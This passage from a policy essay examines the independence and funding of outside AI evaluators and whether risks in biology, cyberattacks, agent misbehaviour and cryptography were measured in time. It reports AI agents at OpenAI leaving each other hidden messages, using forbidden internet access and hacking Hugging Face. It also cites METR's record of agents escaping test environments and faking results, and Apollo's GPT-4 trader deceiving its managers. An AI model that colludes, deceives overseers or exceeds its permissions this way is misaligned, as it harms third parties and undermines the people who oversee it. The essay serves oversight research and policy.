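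OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The investment could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, or make OpenAI more reluctant to share its methods with Goodfire. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Staying on good terms

METR has been unusually open about its need for good relations with developers. In its spring risk report, it wrote that this need had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. As a result, METR allowed silent exits, omitted some unflattering claims, and set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions. By its account, the pressure affected who stayed in the report and how it read more than which tests METR ran.

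One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was a fair description in the spring. It has become less true since September, when Anthropic and OpenAI made promises for which they need an evaluator, although not necessarily METR.

METR has also published findings critical of developers. One heading in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reads "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In March and October, METR reported that three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI had revealed new weaknesses in both companies' monitoring of their own agents. Both companies continued to work with METR. Anthropic gave it employee-like access five months after the critical review, and OpenAI included it in the November programme.

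These cases show that METR can criticise a developer and be invited back, but not how severe its criticism could be before the invitations stopped. METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk in all four of its 2026 reviews, perhaps rightly. Criticism of a company's reasoning harms it much less than a conclusion that it should stop using a model, and no published METR review has yet shown how a developer would respond to such a conclusion. Outsiders also never see the findings of an evaluator that a developer chose not to invite.

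The need for an invitation is strongest for internal models, where the knowledge gap is also widest.

| Evaluator | Support | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; public money from AISI and the European AI Office; free model use; METR takes no payment for assessments | How much each donor gives; the value of the free use |
| Apollo | Market-rate fees that don't depend on findings | What each developer pays |
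| SecureBio | A nonprofit and an early adopter of AEF-1, according to the AI Evaluator Forum | Whether developers pay for its private tests, and how much |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | Whether Anthropic still holds its shares; what OpenAI pays |
| Accenture | A large consulting business, part of it built around Claude | What Anthropic pays it for evaluation |
| AISI and CAISI | Public money | Who pays for the model use in their tests |

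METR's confidentiality rules cover funding and relationships with developers (METR, 2026), so even this fairly open organisation may have arrangements the public doesn't know about.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how payment affects AI evaluators. The best causal evidence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years to test an alternative. They took 473 factories, left 240 under the old system, and made four changes for a randomly chosen group of 233:

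- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the exhaust gas). According to the repeated measurements, 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit.

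Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their character. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

The trial shows that the changes worked together, but not how much each contributed. Random assignment may have caused most of the improvement, or auditors may have become honest because someone was checking their work. A reformer who copied only the central pool would be guessing that payment was the important part.

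### How far the comparison goes

Gujarat's auditors competed to sell factories a document that the law required. METR takes no fee and has a reputation to protect, so the Gujarat trial is weak evidence about METR. It is much better evidence about the audit firms that developers are now hiring under the White House Accord. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a new Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting in January 2028. If the law lets developers pick and pay their auditors, Illinois has adopted the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat.

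Repeated measurements are the hardest part to copy. A technician can return to the same chimney within weeks and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI developer may have changed the model by then, so it would have to save the checkpoint, the agent software and the records for a second team. That team could check a score much more easily than a judgement that the risk is "low", which no instrument measures. Paying for accuracy makes little sense if nobody can establish the right answer.

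Checks also deter less when there are few audits. If checkers repeat one audit in five, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports a year has a 96% chance of having at least one of them checked, while an evaluator who skews three has only a 49% chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, checkers would probably have to repeat part of every important assessment.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

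Disclosure rules are the easiest remedy to adopt. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter goes beyond AEF-1 by also calling for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from such funding, but that doesn't make the request unreasonable. Disclosure can warn readers about a job offer or a donor's shareholdings, but it does very little about the wish to be invited back, which all outside evaluators of unreleased models have.

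Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would hire the evaluators, so evaluators would not be paid directly by the companies they evaluate. The fund wouldn't need to be large. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit with internal documents and staff interviews costs $1 million or more. At that price, two audits a year at each of the six companies in the accord would cost at least $12 million, about a sixth of what METR raised in six months. But if the companies controlled the fund together, evaluators would have a reason to please all of them.

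The trial therefore gives more support to pooled funding combined with assignment by a third party. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject and choose one for each assessment. The choice shouldn't be random, because few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a specialist in deception can't do that work. But the developer shouldn't be the one choosing. Evaluators would then gain less from a reputation for leniency, although developers' staff would also trust them somewhat less and speak to them less openly.

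Publicly funded evaluators do not need fees from developers, but they depend on governments that want their AI industries to grow as well as to be safe. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written for a group of government institutes, calls outside evaluators crucial to "supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI. An evaluator that sees its job this way may hesitate to publish a result that would stop adoption. Public funding also does not guarantee access. AISI has £66 million a year but did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, because the developer was not required to provide it.

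Only a legal right of access would free evaluators from needing a developer's invitation. The European Commission has a version of this right for models on the EU market and can appoint outside experts to exercise it. To cover upcoming capabilities, a law would have to extend the right to models that developers use internally and let the regulator decide who tests them and when.

Developers can give up some control without a law requiring it. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot between Google and AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An evaluator could then ask an awkward question without the developer knowing in advance. The developer would still learn the answer when the evaluator published it, and decide whether to invite the evaluator again.

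## Which risks were measured in time

An evaluator measures a risk in time if the result of a credible outside test is available before anyone uses the capability. A test is credible if it measures the ability the decision depends on and someone other than the developer runs it or can check it. The result can stay confidential as long as it reaches people who can act on it.

The developer's staff start using most models before the public does, so a result can arrive too late for internal use but still in time for release. The margin is the number of days from the result to each group's first use. If staff start using a model on 1 March, an outside result arrives on 10 April and the public gets the model on 1 May, the margin is minus 40 days for internal use and plus 21 days for release.

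Companies have published enough dates to estimate at least roughly these margins for biology, cyberattacks, unauthorised actions by AI agents, and cryptography. These four risks are not a representative sample, because outsiders know about them only through a company's announcement or a visible failure.

### Biology

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, warned that coming models would reach the company's High threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI runs its own tests repeatedly during training, so it can follow an ability as it grows. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as expecting some successors of its o3 model to reach the threshold. OpenAI gave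 no date, but it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, 29 days after the public warning, and treated it as High.

SecureBio and other outside groups had already published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, reporting that o3 scored 43.8% while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Two months later, OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold. The score and the classification could both be right, because the test measures whether a model can answer laboratory questions, while the threshold depends on whether a novice could use the answers to make a weapon. OpenAI conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would build one.

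OpenAI had to decide how strongly to protect its next models. It trained them to withhold detailed laboratory steps, blocked suspicious answers automatically and hired experts to attack these defences. It did this without proof that a model could help a novice, because its framework requires safeguards when OpenAI can't rule that ability out. Outside tests continued with later models, including GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested before its release and OpenAI also treated as High.

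Evaluators therefore measured biological knowledge in time for the public release, but not practical help in a laboratory. Measuring practical help requires trials with people, and OpenAI was still investing in such trials when it gave its warning. Developers now own some of the better tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes one based on the outcomes of real laboratory procedures. The model scored 63.2% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Because the data are proprietary, they stay out of training sets, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

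### Cyberattacks

Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally by about 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and restricted access to selected organisations. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

AISI was well prepared because it had tested cyber abilities since 2023, first by questioning models in a chat, then with exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden text, and finally with simulated networks. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, so AISI may have given Anthropic private results before the announcement, though it published its findings only afterwards.

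Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is stronger evidence of an improvement.

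These results were published at least 42 days too late for Anthropic's internal use, but in time for the related models it released in June. They also helped outsiders judge the dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claims that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. They could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones, because the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

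AISI wrote that such undefended networks would soon fail to distinguish the strongest models, and it planned harder ones with monitoring and real-time responses. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-defended systems. OpenAI gave notice about Astra on 7 August, four months after the Mythos announcement. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached the threshold and would soon go on general release, with its strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An evaluator who waited for OpenAI's notice before building a defended network would have had 25 days to build it before the September announcement.

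### Agents acting without permission

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 began in OpenAI's internal cyber tests, and the agents involved also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its records show agents leaving each other messages from 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team fixed the immediate problems and the tests resumed. The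 people leading that response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July.

It is therefore hard to say when OpenAI "knew". Some staff had seen the behaviour six weeks before the attack, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests had not been told enough to recognise the danger. Information was uneven within the company as well as between it and outsiders.

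METR had warned of this kind of risk in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, eighteen months before the attack. In its spring 2026 pilot, it judged that agents inside four developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But these warnings were too general for a company to use them to decide which model to stop.

METR (2026) also published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later played a smaller part in the attack, on 26 June, the day before the alert. METR focused on what the model could do and, in hindsight, was too reassured by OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, but the staff who received it let the agents continue.

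No outside test results were available when OpenAI decided to run these evaluations with reduced safeguards, or when it decided to resume them in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days after the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the early signs.

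The capability test also contributed to the harm. Each of its 898 tasks required a model to exploit a software flaw, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI concluded that agents facing apparently impossible tasks rarely gave up and some tried increasingly risky methods. Evaluators who write harder tasks to avoid saturation could cause the same problem unless models have an acceptable way to stop.

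Similar incidents had happened before. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". A week after OpenAI's disclosure, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) wrote of an "open secret" among developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permission and one for how much it tried to hide. These scales are useful for comparing incidents, but only once someone has reported them.

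### Cryptography

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that an attacker can't solve in a practical amount of time. A shortcut for solving one of these problems can weaken every system that relies on it, and replacing the cryptographic method can take years.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave the public a clear sign of AI's progress. It reported that Mythos Preview had taken about 60 hours to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that experts had reviewed for two years. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the number of operations needed from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, and Anthropic had shown both to the US government before publication.

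On the same day, outsiders got a test, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), with 191 tasks taken mostly from public competitions run by NIST. A model receives the code of a cryptographic method and writes a program to attack it. That program must beat another program that holds the secret key, and then win again with fresh random numbers. Of 49 methods with known practical attacks, Mythos 5 broke 42 and GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, broke 32. Each of the five models tested also broke between 6 and 12 methods for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, so the test is only partly independent, though anyone can rerun it.

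More serious findings stayed private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the developers and the government had been talking since summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work.

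On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption faster. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". They said the findings posed no immediate threat, but withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said how badly the findings weaken them.

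The main decision was how quickly to replace existing encryption. If the NSA verified the findings, it may have done so in time for the government's own decision, but banks, software companies and independent cryptographers had no result they could check. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new date reflects their level of concern better than the phrase "no immediate threat" does.

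A different discovery that week shows how quickly outsiders can respond when they have the details. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on two standards designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers had concluded by 2 December that the attack was impractical. They could not assess the secret weaknesses in the same way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared while investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

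There was a strong reason for secrecy here, because a successful test against a cipher in use produces an attack on it. Outsiders can avoid producing such an attack by testing models on weakened ciphers, but those scores don't show whether a company has found a flaw in a real one.

| Risk | When developers knew | When outsiders could test | Decision at stake | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | By 18 June 2025 | From April 2025, with question sets | How strongly to protect models released from July 2025 | Yes for knowledge; no for practical help in a laboratory |
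| Cyberattacks (Mythos Preview) | Between about 24 February and 7 April 2026 | Early access for AISI; results published after 7 April | Who should get the model | Apparently not for internal use; yes for the June releases |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Some staff in late May 2026; the full picture from 20 July | After the attack | Whether to run and resume tests with reduced safeguards | No |
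| Cryptography | During the months before December 2026 | Possibly the NSA and CAISI in private; other outsiders still can't | How quickly to replace encryption | Perhaps for the government; no for everyone else |

The table may leave out risks that the government measured in time but did not disclose. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

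### When outsiders were first

Outsiders began measuring scheming before most developers made it much of a priority. In November 2023, Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The model traded on an insider tip despite knowing that its managers disapproved of insider trading, then hid the reason for the trade from them. In December 2024, Apollo tested six models in situations where deception would help them reach a goal, and five schemed in at least one.

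Google DeepMind added deceptive behaviour by models to its safety framework in February 2025. OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, 17 months after Apollo's first experiment. It set thresholds for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, but listed deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards only as research categories, without thresholds.

Apollo needed no advance information for that experiment. It started from an argument about how AI could become dangerous and looked for early forms of the behaviour in a model it could already use. METR did something similar in December 2023, when it offered payment for very hard agent tasks long before models could complete many of them.

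Critics of the early scheming tests called them contrived. In some of Apollo's 2024 experiments, the instructions told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, and few users write that. The objection is weaker after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents under strong pressure to finish impossible tasks also broke rules and sometimes recognised that they were doing so. But those agents had a different goal and many more ways to act than Apollo's stock trader. The early tests showed that the behaviour was possible and worth watching for, but they couldn't have shown when a particular company's agents would attack another company.

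### Does the information gap explain the pattern?

If each developer had told evaluators everything it knew as soon as it knew it, little would have changed in biology, because OpenAI published its warning, outsiders had their question sets, and laboratory trials are slow for everybody. For Mythos Preview, earlier disclosure could have brought AISI's results forward by about six weeks, but evaluators would still have lacked a defended network because nobody had built one.

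Information from the developers would have made the largest difference to the other two risks. An evaluator with OpenAI's records from late May would have had six weeks to recognise what the agents were doing. OpenAI's own staff failed to recognise it with some of the same records, but METR had been studying this danger and would probably have taken the messages more seriously. In cryptography, even skilled outsiders can't assess a weakness if they aren't told which standard it affects.

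The information gap between developers and evaluators doesn't explain why the first systematic cryptanalysis test appeared only in July 2026, since the ciphers and decades of published attacks on them were available to anyone. Fluri and colleagues also consider practical attacks unusually easy to score, because a program either wins the game or loses it. If evaluators chose which tests to build by how easy they are to score, this one should have been among the earliest.

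Ease of measurement matters more in other areas. Marking a virology answer is easier than watching novices work in a laboratory for weeks, and counting captured files is easier than judging whether an agent knew it was exceeding its permission. Even in cryptography, only complete attacks are easy to check. Mythos Preview found its AES improvement in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that a computer-checked proof helps only if someone has stated the theorem correctly, which often takes a human expert.

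A shortage of evaluators probably explains some of the missing tests. With more cryptographers working on AI, the field could have built a benchmark in 2025, and with more biologists it could have started laboratory trials sooner. But more evaluators would have helped with OpenAI's internal model only if OpenAI had let them examine it. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seemed "downstream" of evaluators' dependence on voluntary access.

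He is right about the windows and connections, but the science of testing is also immature, which is a separate problem. Cisco had complete access to its own security models and still had to develop a new benchmark, because it had no better way to measure them. METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than many evaluators get, but could not produce a reliable time horizon for it.

Developers' choice of threat models seems to best explain which risks were measured in time. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, and evaluators had tests ready for both. Unauthorised behaviour during development had no threshold of its own. However, AISI and SecureBio may have chosen the same subjects for the same reason as the companies, because both are plausible routes to mass harm. Evaluators also influenced developers. METR was promoting policies that link capabilities to safeguards in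 September 2023, before most developers had one. Apollo's work on scheming shows that outsiders can choose a different threat if they have the money and staff.

Four risks are too few to separate this many causes with confidence. The evidence suggests that when evaluators already have a suitable test, the information gap mostly delays results, as it did for Mythos Preview. When no test exists, this is more often because nobody chose the threat early enough or knew how to measure it than because of the information gap. Misbehaviour that first appears inside a developer combines both problems, which makes it the risk outsiders are least likely to measure in time.

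### Which tests need advance notice

OpenAI gave 25 to 29 days' notice in cybersecurity and biology, which is long enough to run many existing tests but far too short to build a new suite. Evaluators therefore have to build most tests in advance, based on public trends, and use a developer's notice to decide when to run them and on which model.

Public trends were good enough to justify harder cyber tests. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months in February. Over the five months to April, capabilities would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 under the first estimate and about 2.1 under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. An evaluator who relied on that trend would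 have made the tests too easy, but would have known to start building defended networks.

Laboratory trials with novices should also start without waiting for notice, because they take so long and are already clearly needed. The same is true of tests of how agents behave when a task is impossible, or when they find a way to contact other agents. OpenAI has published enough about the July attack for outsiders to design safe simulations of both situations.

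Cryptanalysis needs a finer scale of difficulty. Researchers weaken a cipher by reducing its rounds, the number of times it repeats its scrambling operation. The best attack on AES takes roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six, and about 2^100 for seven, so a model that can break six rounds could improve a great deal and still be unable to break seven. Fluri and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose intermediate versions of many other methods, but some contained accidental flaws that models exploited. Cryptographers could improve the scale now, using only public material.

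Evaluators need notice most when a model departs from the trend, or when its training produces behaviour that earlier models did not show. No outsider could have inferred from public models that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in May. OpenAI could have given useful notice by promptly describing what its staff had seen, even if they did not yet understand it. For cryptography, a developer could report an unreleased model's scores on weakened ciphers. Evaluators would learn that the ability had jumped, and the developer would not have to reveal which real cipher was in danger.
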